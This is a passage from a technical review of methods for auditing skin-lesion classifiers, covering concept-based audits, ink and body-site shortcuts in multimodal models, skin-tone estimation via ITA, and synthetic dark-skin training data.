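Kim, Gadgil and colleagues suggest that developers could use the findings to improve data collection and training, but they did not try to correct the two hospital classifiers. Instead, they built a classifier that takes the concept scores as inputs, a design known as a concept bottleneck model. MONET scores each image for a short list of concepts, and a linear formula adds up the scores, each multiplied by a learned weight that a doctor can read directly.

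Dermatologists chose 11 concepts, mostly from the ABCDE rule. An image gets a high score for a concept such as an irregular lesion only if it matches that phrase better than phrases for the opposite, such as a regular lesion. On clinical images from Fitzpatrick17k and DDI, the average AUC over 20 random splits was 0.892 for melanoma against its lookalikes and 0.805 for malignant against benign. These AUCs were higher on average than those of a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, and higher than those of the same design with CLIP's scores. Using all 48 SkinCon concepts raised the AUC for malignancy to 0.854 but barely changed it for melanoma.

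The weights looked sensible, with the ABCDE concepts and "blue" counting towards melanoma and "regular" counting against it. The formula has no input for rulers or stickers, so it cannot use them directly, but an artifact could still affect the result by changing the score for a permitted concept. For instance, violet ink beside a mole might raise its score for "blue". The team did not test this by adding ink. The researchers had removed near-duplicates, but the test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the AUCs are weak evidence of performance on external data.

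### Later models that also attempt a correction

Two newer systems derive concepts from the images instead of starting from a fixed list of phrases, and then act on what they find.

*S²COPE* (2026) trains a generator to write its own concept phrases. On 29,967 ISIC images, it produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given the names of artifacts. The researchers did use patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter on. The filter identified images containing patches with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. The researchers then retrained the final classifier on the filtered data and pasted patches into malignant test images that it had classified correctly. The patches caused errors on 74.9% of these images before retraining and 59.9% after.

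That intervention on the images shows that the classifier relied on patches and that filtering the data removed only a small part of the reliance. By the same measure, the error rate of Nauta and colleagues' classifier fell from about 78% to about 39% when they retrained it on images with the patches painted out. Painting out the patches seems to have worked better than filtering, though the networks and test images differ.

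*DermFM-Zero* corrects for artifacts inside the network. It trains a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any image, and uses the model's text network to name each feature. For ISIC images with rulers, pen markings or hair, it finds the five features that respond most strongly to each artifact and switches them off during classification. This raised the AUC by between 12% and 38%, depending on the artifact, without retraining, which indicates that the features were hurting predictions on those images. The result does not establish what the same classifier would do if someone erased the ruler from the photograph, because features that respond to rulers may also respond to other things.

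The approach's results also depend on the underlying model. With *DermFM-Zero*'s activations, a melanoma classifier built on the discovered features had an AUC of 0.939 on Derm7pt images, close to the 0.947 of a classifier that used the activations directly. With MONET's activations, the discovered features gave an AUC of 0.765, lower than the 0.811 from a fixed list of concepts.

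## Ink markings and body site in large multimodal models

A large multimodal model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users don't have to train it on skin lesions first. They can show it a photograph and ask whether the lesion is benign or malignant (zero-shot prompting), or also include solved examples in the prompt (in-context learning). The prompt is in effect part of the classifier, so audit results from one prompt may not hold for another.

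### Example images and skin tone

Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025), in *BiasICL*, tested three commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the DDI photographs. They used only images of the lightest and darkest skin types, 311 as a pool of examples and 104 for testing.

The models tended to answer "malignant" more often when a higher proportion of the examples in the prompt were malignant. If malignancy was more common among the examples from one skin-tone group, the models also predicted it more often for new patients from that group. The gap between the groups' average predictions reached about 30 percentage points.

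The team then removed this cause by giving both groups the same share of malignant examples as in the test set. GPT-4o had treated the two groups about equally without examples, but with them it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin than on light. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cancers detected with the share of malignant predictions that are correct, rose for dark skin and fell for light skin, whichever skin tone the examples showed. Each group had only 13 malignant test images, so a few changed answers could shift F1 substantially. Xu and colleagues did not find the cause of these changes.

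### How visual concept ranking works

Janizek and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, designed visual concept ranking to look for the cause. The method needs a model's gradients, which companies don't expose, so the team used OpenFlamingo, a family of open models from 2023. One of these, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, also got better on dark skin and worse on light skin when they added examples.

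The method has four steps:

1. A separate image–text model, OpenCLIP, scores every photograph against every word on a long list. The list holds the 20,000 commonest English words plus dermatology terms.
2. The auditor runs the photographs through the multimodal model with a fixed prompt and records the activations in one layer, at the last position of the text. For each word, a regression then predicts the word's scores from these activations. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector for that word.
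3. Gradients measure how much a small step along the vector changes the log-probability of the answer "malignant". The average over all photographs is the word's score.
4. The auditor repeats the procedure on random resamples of the photographs and tests whether the word's average score differs from zero. With 20,000 words, the p-value must be below 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025.

If the derivatives along the vector for "tattoo" are 0.46 for one photograph and 0.10 for another, the word's score is their average, 0.28. TCAV would use only their signs, which are both positive.

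The long word list is the main advance on TCAV, because the auditor can find ink without suspecting it first. Ranking 20,000 words instead of 500 added only eight seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

The significance test is less strict than its tiny threshold makes it look. It tests whether a word's score is reliably different from zero, and because a computer can produce any number of resamples, even a very small effect will eventually pass. Unlike TCAV, it does not compare a word with random directions. The ranking is therefore more useful than the p-values.

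### Tests on drawn shapes

Janizek and colleagues checked the method against known answers by drawing simple images with pairs of opposite features, such as squares and circles. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B to label the images positive or negative, and varied how strongly each feature correlated with the label. The test images contained every combination of features equally often, so the difference between the model's answers with and without a feature measured that feature's true effect.

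Across 800 results, the correlation between the method's scores and the true effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the method failed on the other two, left versus right and top versus bottom. In a skin photograph, this kind of audit could therefore miss a cue that consists only of position, such as an off-centre lesion. Attribution maps are better suited to detecting such cues.

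Two of the six successes depended on words chosen after the researchers had seen the ranking. The words "empty" and "filled" were not significant for hollow and solid ellipses, so the researchers used "loops" and "spots" from the top of the ranking instead. They chose "bars" and "cube" the same way for striped and solid rectangles. This probably makes the correlations for those pairs look better than an auditor who chose the words in advance could expect.

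In a harder test, the audit data differed from the training data. In training, feature A appeared in every positive image and no negative one, while feature B appeared in 10% of the positive images and 90% of the negative ones. In the audit, B appeared in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones.

A method that only correlates features with answers is misleading about B here. The model still answers "positive" when it finds A, and B now usually accompanies A, so B seems to push the answer towards "positive". Across the 60 trials, a correlational method resembling MONET gave B the expected negative sign only 18% of the time, compared with 92% for visual concept ranking. Both methods were right about A at least 98% of the time.

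The 92% depends on treating the negative sign as correct, which the researchers did because of how they had built the training data. But A alone predicted the label perfectly, so a model could have learned to ignore B. Their correlational method was also simpler than MONET's audit procedure, which compares clusters of similar images. When the audit images resembled the training images, the correlational method matched the true effects slightly better than visual concept ranking did.

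Drawn shapes are also much simpler than skin. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 control classifiers to detect one checklist criterion each, and TCAV, which also relies on concept vectors, missed the target criterion in five of them.

### Ink under the names "tattoo" and "purpura"

Janizek and colleagues then ranked words for OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct on the DDI photographs, separately for light and dark skin and for prompts with and without example images. In every setting except light skin with example images, the words that raised the malignancy score included "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin) or both.

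The photographs that best matched these words mostly showed blue or purple marks like those dermatologists draw before a biopsy. OpenCLIP had returned only the closest words available, and a person had to look at the photographs to recognise the marks as surgical ink.

From the ranking, the team predicted that ink would raise the malignancy score on dark skin with either prompt, but on light skin only when the prompt contained no example images. To test this, they used Gemini 3 to generate close-ups of bare skin in both tone groups and drew four purple dots at random places on each. They compared the log-probability of "malignant" with and without the dots, using randomly rotated, shifted and cropped copies of each picture.

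The results matched the prediction in all four settings. Because the researchers changed the picture and measured the change in output, the results are evidence that the model responds to the dots, which a ranking of words alone could not provide. The response can also depend on the prompt. With the network's weights unchanged, 16 solved examples removed the effect on light skin but not on dark skin.

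This result calls for caution for three reasons. First, the generated skin had no lesions, although the prompt referred to "this lesion". A dark purple dot on bare skin could pass for a mole, so the model may have been classifying the dots themselves. Brown dots would have been a useful control, as would ink beside a real lesion, which the Heidelberg experiment used.

Second, the log-probability of "malignant" can rise without the diagnosis changing. If the dots raised the probability of "malignant" from 0.10 to 0.15 and that of "benign" from 0.20 to 0.30, the measured score would go up, but "benign" would still be twice as likely.

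Third, the ink result does not yet explain why examples helped on dark skin and hurt on light skin. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example images may contain different amounts of ink for different skin tones. Whether a model should do better or worse when it stops responding to ink depends on how ink is distributed in the test images. Every DDI lesion, benign or malignant, was biopsied, so ink may be a poor clue to the diagnosis there. If so, a model that stopped responding to ink on light skin should have improved. Counting the inked images by diagnosis and skin tone would be a useful first check, and repeating the performance test with ink-free examples would be a better one.

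### Faces and scalps

When the slightly larger OpenFlamingo-4B was given examples in the prompt, the words that most lowered the malignancy score included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The photographs that best matched "neck" showed patients' faces and necks, and those that best matched "hair" showed scalps more than hair in general.

The team placed generated patches of light skin on pictures of faces or scalps and compared them with patches on a plain skin background. The model gave "malignant" a significantly lower probability on both faces and scalps. The team describes this as a lower score for "identical lesions", but the generated patches had no lesions. A picture of a face also shows eyes and clothing and is taken from farther away, so the experiment shows an effect of the background as a whole rather than of body site alone.

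Body site is harder to class as an artifact than ink, because doctors also consider where a lesion is and a model could be right to do the same. But a model that lowers its score for lesions on the face or scalp could miss skin cancers, which are common there because those areas get a lot of sun.

Other audit methods would probably have had difficulty finding this, because a face fills much of the picture. Attribution maps work best for small regions, and a generator like DeGrave's would have to redraw most of the image and then restore it. The word ranking detects such diffuse features fairly easily, although it doesn't show which part of the background matters.

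Janizek and colleagues found a similar problem to ink markings in chest X-rays, where "wiring" ranked among the top words for an abnormal result. The X-rays that matched this word showed pacemaker leads and other devices. Like a surgeon's pen marks, these devices are there because a doctor already thought something was wrong.

### What DermFM-Zero's automatic discovery found

Foundation models for dermatology, such as MONET, are trained on large collections of skin images and then used for many tasks. DermFM-Zero's developers have gone furthest in looking for artifacts inside their model. They use a sparse autoencoder to extract features from it, then fit a malignancy classifier that gives zero weight to all but the most useful features. Software matches each remaining feature to one word from a fixed medical vocabulary.

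On clinical photographs, the feature names included "arm", "ear" and "face" as well as properties of the lesion. Only features with some weight in the classifier received names, so the classifier apparently used body site, as OpenFlamingo-4B did. These names have the same weakness as "tattoo". Each feature must take a different word, so if two features both respond to ink, at least one will get a misleading name.

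Yan and colleagues chose rulers, pen marks and hair as artifacts before they searched for matching features, so these artifacts did not emerge from this automatic procedure in the same way. They grouped 70,853 ISIC images by appearance and checked them by hand to obtain sets with a single kind of artifact. They then looked for the five features that responded most strongly to each artifact.

They did test suppression, but the AUC gains of up to 38% came from extreme trap splits. In training, every melanoma had the artifact and no other lesion did, and in testing, the reverse was true. The sets were also small, with 471 to 610 training images and 246 to 649 test images for each artifact.

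On such a test, almost anything that weakens the artifact's influence will help. The result is good evidence that the features carried the artifact into the classifier's predictions. It doesn't show how suppression would affect predictions on ordinary clinical images, where artifacts are only weakly related to the diagnosis. All the images came from the ISIC archive, so the correction has not been shown to work on external data.

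### Image quality and skin tone in Google's model

Google's Derm Foundation turns a skin photograph into a list of 6,144 numbers, on which a developer can train a small classifier. Xu, Gui and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Framework for Evaluating the Efficacy of Foundation Embedding Models in Healthcare* that evaluations of such models should cover confounders as well as accuracy and fairness. They tested one confounder, image quality, and did not test ink or rulers.

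Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.76 on DDI, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for the three older classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues had tested. The comparison is biased towards the newer model because its final classifier was trained on other DDI images, while the older ones were not trained on any.

For the quality test, they used ratings by three dermatologists to pick out the better and worse DDI photographs, and trained and tested classifiers on each group. These are the AUCs:

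| Training images | Tested on high quality | Tested on low quality |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Low quality | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that image quality significantly affects performance. The table is odd support for that, since each classifier did better on the kind of image it had not trained on. As they point out, this is probably because testing on images of the same quality meant splitting one group into training and test sets, which left fewer images for training. The results may therefore mostly reflect the amount of training data.

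Their findings on skin tone are clearer. They compared pairs of photographs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The average similarity was 0.55 for two benign lesions on light skin, 0.50 for a benign and a malignant lesion on light skin, and 0.37 for two benign lesions, one on light skin and one on dark. Skin tone, or something in the photographs that correlates with it, therefore separated the images more than diagnosis did.

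That describes what the model encodes, which a classifier built on it might not use. The choice of training patients did affect performance, though. On dark skin, a classifier trained on light skin had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for one trained on dark skin. *DermFM*, a 2025 abstract also about Google's model and unrelated to DermFM-Zero, reports lower sensitivity for Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6 on other datasets. Giving more weight to under-represented groups in training reduced the gap but did not close it.

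Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, found that no skin-tone group consistently had the worst results across models. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of four models and measured the gap in balanced accuracy on DDI between the skin-tone groups with the best and worst results. The gap was 0.14 for DermLIP and 0.10 for MONET. A general-purpose vision model did worst on the darkest skin (0.18), and a network trained on dermoscopic cancer images did worst on the lightest (0.14).

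The test groups had 55 to 77 images each, perhaps 16 or so of them malignant. With so few images, the best and worst of three groups would typically differ by about 0.1 by chance, even if the model were equally good on all three. These gaps could therefore reflect a real effect of skin tone, but for MONET at least, they could also be due to chance alone.

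## Skin tone measured from the image

Kunwor and colleagues could compare skin-tone groups because DDI records a skin type for every patient. Most ISIC images have no such label, so researchers who audit ISIC-trained classifiers have usually estimated skin tone from the photograph.

Researchers have used these estimates to study whether a classifier is less accurate for patients with dark skin and whether the skin tone in the picture changes its score. These questions are easy to confuse. A classifier that ignores the surrounding skin can still do worse on dark skin, for instance if those patients have diseases that were rare in its training data. A classifier that raises every score on dark skin by the same amount gives those patients more false alarms without changing its AUC for them.

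### From pixels to an angle

The usual estimate is the individual typology angle (ITA). It uses the CIELAB colour system, in which L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The angle, in degrees, is

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π.

A larger angle means lighter skin. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, applied it to two public collections with these limits:

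| Category | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tanned | 10° to 28° |
| Dark | 10° or below |

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Mask the lesion. A segmentation network, which outlines objects in a picture, separates the lesion from the healthy skin.
2. Select the skin pixels. The program converts the healthy pixels to CIELAB and drops those whose L* or b* lies more than one standard deviation from the average.
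3. Average the angle over the remaining pixels.
4. Look up the category.

Suppose the healthy skin around a mole has an L* of 65 and a b* of 15. The angle is then arctan((65 − 50)/15), or 45°, which is light. Under a dimmer lamp, the same skin might have an L* of 57. If b* stayed at 15, the angle would be arctan(7/15), or 25°, which is tanned. In practice b* would also fall a little, to about 13.5, but that would give 27° and the same wrong category. A yellower lamp that raised b* to 25 and left L* at 65 would give 31°, which is intermediate.

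In Kinyanjui and colleagues' data, the angle closely follows brightness. The correlation between an image's ITA and the median grey level of its healthy skin was 0.98 in HAM10000 and 0.94 in SD-136, a set of 4,467 clinical images of 136 skin diseases. A high correlation is expected because real differences in skin tone also change the grey level, but it means that the angle is a poor way to distinguish dark skin from underexposure.

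The masks were a smaller problem, at least on the skin in these collections. Angles computed from the network's masks and from reference masks differed by 0.4° on average in HAM10000 and 3.6° in SD-136. However, a 2024 study by Benčević and colleagues, summarised in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, found that segmentation networks outlined lesions less well on darker skin, so the masks may be less accurate where they matter most.

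In both collections most images fell between 34.5° and 48°, in the light and intermediate categories. SD-136 had more images towards the dark end.

### Dermatologists, crowds and the algorithm

The alternative is to have people look at the picture and assign a Fitzpatrick skin type. They can judge only by colour, whereas a doctor who assigns one in person also considers hair, eyes and a history of sunburn.

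*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compares three dermatologists' skin tone labels for 320 textbook photographs with those of two crowdsourcing companies and an ITA algorithm, to find out how well they agree.

| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
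| Crowd, Scale AI | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Crowd, Centaur Labs | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| ITA algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

The crowds agreed with the dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with each other. The algorithm did much worse, even though the team had chosen the limits that convert ITA to a skin type to match the dermatologists' labels on these same images. This is partly because the colour filter that selects skin pixels in clinical photographs often failed to exclude white underwear on dark-skinned patients, which made them look lighter.

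The crowd labels were also less reliable on some images. Groh and colleagues had both companies label Fitzpatrick17k, and the two labels differed by more than one type on 1,365 of 13,865 images. On a sample of 70 such images, the dermatologists' correlation with each other fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and some of the crowd labels agreed with the dermatologists significantly less than the dermatologists agreed with each other. The algorithm's correlation with the dermatologists was about zero. Groh and colleagues recommend against labelling clinical datasets by algorithm and suggest using a crowd and sending the disputed images to experts.

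Expert agreement may be less solid than those figures suggest. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, three annotators using the Fitzpatrick scale had an intraclass correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.87), where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was no higher on the Monk scale, a newer set of ten shades, at 0.64.

### Checking the photograph against the skin

Raters can agree with one another and all be wrong, so a direct measurement of skin colour is a better reference. For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, in roughly equal numbers for each Fitzpatrick type, and measured the skin of 47 with a colorimeter, which reads colour directly from the skin's surface. Three readings of the same spot agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation 0.98).

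The team then took dermoscopic images of the same spots and computed ITA from the pixels. Agreement with the colorimeter ranged from 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the dermatoscope's lighting mode. The images showed skin without lesions, so a bad mask can't explain the low agreement. Weir and colleagues think the likely causes are the lighting mode and each device's colour processing, although they had calibrated the white balance of both cameras at the start of the study.

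This result is the strongest evidence against ITA in dermoscopy, and it comes from only two cameras at one hospital. An archive assembled from many clinics over two decades contains far more variation.

People identified Fitzpatrick type better than the pixel calculation did on the dermoscopic images of lesions. Majority labels from 1,327 users of an annotation app matched the patient's recorded type 55.8% of the time. Agreement was highest at the ends of the scale, at 79.6% for type VI and 74.2% for type I, and lowest for type IV, at 36.1%. Some of the mismatch comes from the scale itself, because the clinic's label was based on patients' answers about burning and tanning, and people of the same type can have visibly different skin. In the colorimeter readings, the Fitzpatrick types overlapped more than the Monk shades did, though the Monk shades also formed only weak groups.

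Automatic labelling is no longer limited to ITA. *Beyond Fitzpatrick* presents software that assigns both Fitzpatrick and Monk categories. Its developers tested it on 323 images from three-dimensional patient scans and 1,062 AI-generated images. They compared its output with labels agreed by two trained researchers, so a high score would mean that the software reproduces human labels, including any errors in them.

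### Four methods, one set of images

The disagreement matters most where researchers have used ITA to judge fairness. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compared four published ways of computing ITA on the 10,015 images of HAM10000.

| Method | How it finds healthy skin | How it reaches one value per image |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation network | a network like the one Kinyanjui and colleagues used | medians of L* and b* |
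| Colour thresholds | discards the lesion by its grey level, then keeps pixels in a range of skin colours | average colour |
| Edge patches | takes eight small squares near the edge of the picture | ITA of the lightest square |
| White balance | corrects the colours on the assumption that the picture is grey on average, then separates the lesion by its histogram | not fully documented |

With the same category limits, the four methods produced clearly different distributions of skin tone. They also disagreed on individual images. The patch method assigned the lightest category to every image that the segmentation method placed in the two darkest, and the segmentation method assigned the second-lightest category to most of the patch method's darkest images.

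Some of this comes from how the code for the patch method computes an arctangent. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei developed the method and used it in another 2022 paper, *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, to label skin tone so that they could remove a classifier's tone bias. Their code used the ordinary arctangent, which gives the right answer only when b* is positive, but bluish light or a particular camera can push b* below zero. For a bright patch with an L* of 70 and a b* of −5, the ratio (L* − 50)/b* is 20/(−5) = −4, and the ordinary arctangent gives −76°, which is "dark". The two-argument arctangent, which keeps track of the signs, gives 104°, which is "very light".

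When Kalb and colleagues made this one change, 21.6% of the images moved from a darker category to the lightest. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's debiasing therefore used labels that in many cases reflected a blue cast. A network that unlearns such labels may learn to ignore the camera's colour balance. That could well be useful, but any gain from it is not evidence that the network had relied on skin tone.

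With the arithmetic corrected, the patch and segmentation methods both labelled about 99% of HAM10000 images as showing skin of intermediate tone or lighter. Only eight images received a darker label from both methods. A dermatologist judged that these eight probably showed Fitzpatrick type III skin or lighter, so they were probably dark photographs of fairly light skin. Kalb and colleagues concluded that HAM10000 presumably contains no dark skin.

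They then trained one classifier on HAM10000 and broke down its balanced accuracy by skin tone, using the same predictions each time and changing only the tone labels:

- With the segmentation method, accuracy fell from the lightest skin to the darker categories.
- With the original patch method, accuracy was lowest at both ends of the scale.
- With the corrected patch method, accuracy was lowest on the lightest skin and tended to rise as skin got darker.

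An auditor could have reported that this classifier was unfair to dark skin, to light skin or to both, depending on the method used to measure skin tone, a choice most readers would not notice. The dataset has almost no dark skin, so all three patterns probably reflect lighting, hair and the different mix of lesions that each method put in each skin-tone category.

### Does accuracy differ by skin tone?

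Kinyanjui and colleagues had also looked for a trend by training a classifier on each of their two collections and fitting a line to accuracy against ITA. For HAM10000 the slope was zero, with a confidence interval of −0.001 to 0.001 per degree. Given Kalb's result, this is not evidence of equal performance on dark skin, because the test included almost no dark skin.

For SD-136 the slope was −0.002 per degree, with an interval from −0.003 to −0.001. Kinyanjui and colleagues describe this as no particular trend, but the interval excludes zero. Over the 45 degrees between the limits for "very light" and "dark", that slope would mean accuracy about nine percentage points higher on darker skin. The images also differ in disease, and with 136 diseases spread over eight tone categories, the effects of disease and tone could easily be confounded. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that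 a classifier will be less accurate on darker skin.

DDI is better suited to the question. Its tone labels come from in-person visits and a review by two dermatologists, and *DDI-CoCo* (2024) lists 208 images of skin types I–II, 241 of III–IV and 207 of V–VI. DDI's lightest and darkest groups are matched, which removes the most obvious alternative explanations. All three classifiers that Daneshjou and colleagues tested did worse on dark skin. An early version of their study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), reports that one of the three, DeepDerm, had trained on images from the same sites as DDI, so unfamiliar cameras and clinics are a less likely explanation for its poor results.

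*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of the field, notes that the team narrowed the gap by fine-tuning the networks, or training them further, on DDI's diverse images. This is good evidence that the networks had lacked suitable training examples. It is weaker evidence that they would now do well on dark skin photographed elsewhere, because the training and test images were of the same kind and all came from Stanford. DeepDerm gained little on dark skin from Yan and colleagues' rule to ignore it, so training a network on more patients with dark skin seems to work better than telling it to ignore dark skin.

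Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, reports that accuracy tended to be higher for Fitzpatrick types I–III than for IV–VI. Accuracy also fell substantially in community and smartphone settings, so the gap between skin types is only one of several problems with using a classifier outside the clinic.

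It is disputed how much of the drop in performance on new data is due to skin tone. Kunwor and colleagues accept that skin tone has an effect, and measured a small one on DDI, but they argue that a change in the mix of diseases may account for more of the drop. They cite a study by Rikhye and colleagues of a commercial teledermatology system, in which the distribution of conditions explained the differences in error better than demographics did. The two explanations overlap, because some diseases are more common in people with dark skin and therefore rarer in most training sets. A classifier that fails on those diseases will make more errors on patients with dark skin, regardless of how it uses skin colour.

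*DDI-CoCo* treats contrast, the colour difference between a lesion and the skin around it, as a factor separate from skin tone. A brown mole stands out less on brown skin, so a classifier that depends on contrast could lose accuracy there without having learned anything about the patient's skin type.

Two 2025 papers object to comparing skin-tone groups at all. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* found on two datasets that fairness measures changed with how the researchers divided skin colour into categories. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* treats skin tone as a continuous quantity and finds that accuracy is related to how many training images have a similar tone. A group average can hide poor results for people with unusual tones inside a well-represented group. Both papers propose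 giving rarer tones more weight in training, which is sensible, but if the tone values come from the photographs, the extra weight could go to pictures with unusual lighting.

### Does skin tone itself move the score?

None of the comparisons above changes the skin tone in an image, so they can't answer the second question. That question arose from DeGrave and colleagues' generated images, where the skin around the lesion was often darker in the version their classifiers scored as malignant, but the darkening could have been a difference in lighting.

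Weir and colleagues ran the winner of the 2020 ISIC challenge on 587 dermoscopic images of lesions, all presumed benign because a dermatologist had just examined the patients. DeGrave's team had audited a smaller reconstruction of the same system. The full system's scores were similar across most skin tones but higher on average for Monk shades 8 and 9, the darkest in the study. This is some further evidence for the direction that the generated images suggested.

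Only 38 images had those two shades, and they came from a few patients, so the result is fragile. The comparison also used different lesions for different skin tones. Moles on dark skin may be darker, and a classifier could score them higher for that reason alone. At most, the comparison shows that the output correlates with skin tone.

Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, tested the effect of skin tone by changing the skin around a lesion while keeping the lesion the same. They trained an EfficientNet-B4, a standard image network, on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000. They then cut the lesion out of each of 150 images and placed it on six synthetic skin backgrounds, one for each Fitzpatrick type. The network's melanoma classification flipped in 19.8% of the 900 combinations. For a single lesion, the highest and lowest melanoma probabilities across the six backgrounds differed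 by 0.25 on average.

The second figure is more informative. Pasting a lesion onto new skin also removes hair, rulers and dark corners, which alone could change the classifier's prediction. But this removal is the same for all six backgrounds, so the variation between them must come from the skin colour or its contrast with the lesion.

The masks used to cut out the lesions overlapped poorly with dermatologists' outlines, sharing on average only 42% of the combined area. Many cut-outs must therefore have lost part of the lesion or kept a patch of the original skin, and a leftover patch would look stranger on a dark background than on a light one. The backgrounds were also artificial textures, not photographs of dark skin. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that this network responds to the colour around a lesion, but it remains uncertain how much a real patient's skin tone would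 change the score.

Attia and Mukherjee also tried ITA on their test images and gave it up. Many of the images it labelled "dark" were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion's own pigment.

### Training on artificial dark skin

Because there are so few real images of dark skin, several researchers have tried to make synthetic ones. It matters whether they then tested on real images.

*Improving Skin Color Diversity in Cancer Detection* (Rezk, Eltorki and El-Dakhakhni, 2022) used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the colours and textures of another, to turn 920 clinical images of light and intermediate skin into 2,760 images with tan, brown or black skin. Eight dermatologists diagnosed a sample of the generated lesions correctly 75% of the time, so the images had kept much of their medical content.

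On a test set of 607 real photographs from a separate atlas, a ResNet-50 trained without the generated images had an AUC of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.68), and one trained with them had an AUC of 0.72 (0.67 to 0.77). The intervals barely overlap. Accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76, but AUC is the better measure here because 84% of the test images were malignant, so a program that always answered "malignant" would have been more accurate than both networks. The AUC was calculated on the whole test set, in which 276 images showed tan, brown or black skin, so the gain cannot be attributed to darker skin alone.

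Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, produced more images but did less testing. The dataset has 10,000 generated images, half with medium and half with dark skin, each 128 pixels square. For the dark images, the program blended each generated picture with a single shade of brown, which made up 80% of the result. If the blending covers the lesion as well as the skin, as the description implies, a lesion 40 units darker than its surroundings ends up only 8 units darker.

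The labels have a more basic problem. The paper's introduction says that the generator takes the diagnosis into account, but the network described later receives only random noise and a skin tone. Kabir then assigned diagnoses to the finished images in the proportions found in HAM10000. If the description is complete, an image labelled "melanoma" may not look like one.

Adding the images raised a classifier's accuracy on seven diagnoses from 17.7% to 24.9%. Both figures are very low. Two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show moles, so always answering "mole" would score 67% on a test set with the same mix. Kabir presents the dataset as material for experiments, does not claim that it is clinically realistic, and reports no test on real images of dark skin.

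Attia and Mukherjee also used the background swap as a correction. They added a copy of each training image with the surrounding skin repainted in a synthetic tone and trained the network again. The retrained network's predictions flipped in 5.4% of the combinations, down from 19.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary HAM10000 images hardly changed.

They also had 100 real dermoscopic images of dark skin, 50 of them melanomas, from parts of the ISIC archive outside HAM10000. Here the correction did almost nothing:

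| Network | HAM10000 test images | Real dark-skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training set | 84.8% | 64.0% |
| Balanced set plus repainted copies | 83.6% | 66.0% |
| Full, unbalanced training set | 74.3% | 82.0% |

The correction led to two more correct classifications out of 100 images. The network that did best on dark skin had no correction and was trained on all 6,998 images, in which melanomas were heavily outnumbered. It had done worst on the HAM10000 test images. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its larger training set covered more of the variety in the new images. If so, the amount and range of real training data mattered far more here than background colour.

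They attribute much of the drop to unfamiliar images, since 37 of the 100 were statistically unlike anything in the training data. On the other 63, the balanced network reached 81.0% and the corrected one 79.4%. This explanation is reasonable, but excluding the 37 images doesn't help the patients they came from. The corrected network also ranked the 63 less well, with an AUC of 0.676 against 0.796 for the network it was meant to improve.

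A control experiment explains part of this. Attia and Mukherjee repeated the training with random backgrounds that did not resemble skin, and the network became just as stable. Its accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds was 81.6%, compared with 81.0% after training with realistic tones. The method taught the network to pay less attention to the area around a lesion, but not what a melanoma looks like on dark skin, because every lesion it trained on still came from HAM10000.

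## Audits tested on classifiers whose shortcut is known

Lucieri and colleagues concluded that a network reasoned much as dermatologists do, but nobody knew for certain which features it used. The same is true of almost every audit of a real classifier. Testers can avoid this problem by building the classifier themselves. They plant an artifact in the training images, or train a network to detect one chosen feature, and then check whether an audit method reports it. They also need to test the method on a network without the shortcut, because a method that flagged everything would find every planted artifact.

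Skin-lesion classifiers are well suited to testing audits against a known shortcut. Software can easily draw a dot or a black rim on any share of the photographs. ISIC 2019 has labels for real artifacts, so a tester can compare a planted one with the rulers and plasters in the same collection. Derm7pt has doctors' labels for named medical signs, so a tester can train a network to detect blood vessels, for example, and know what an audit of it should report. The images come from several hospitals with different cameras and patients, so there are also natural shortcuts to look for.

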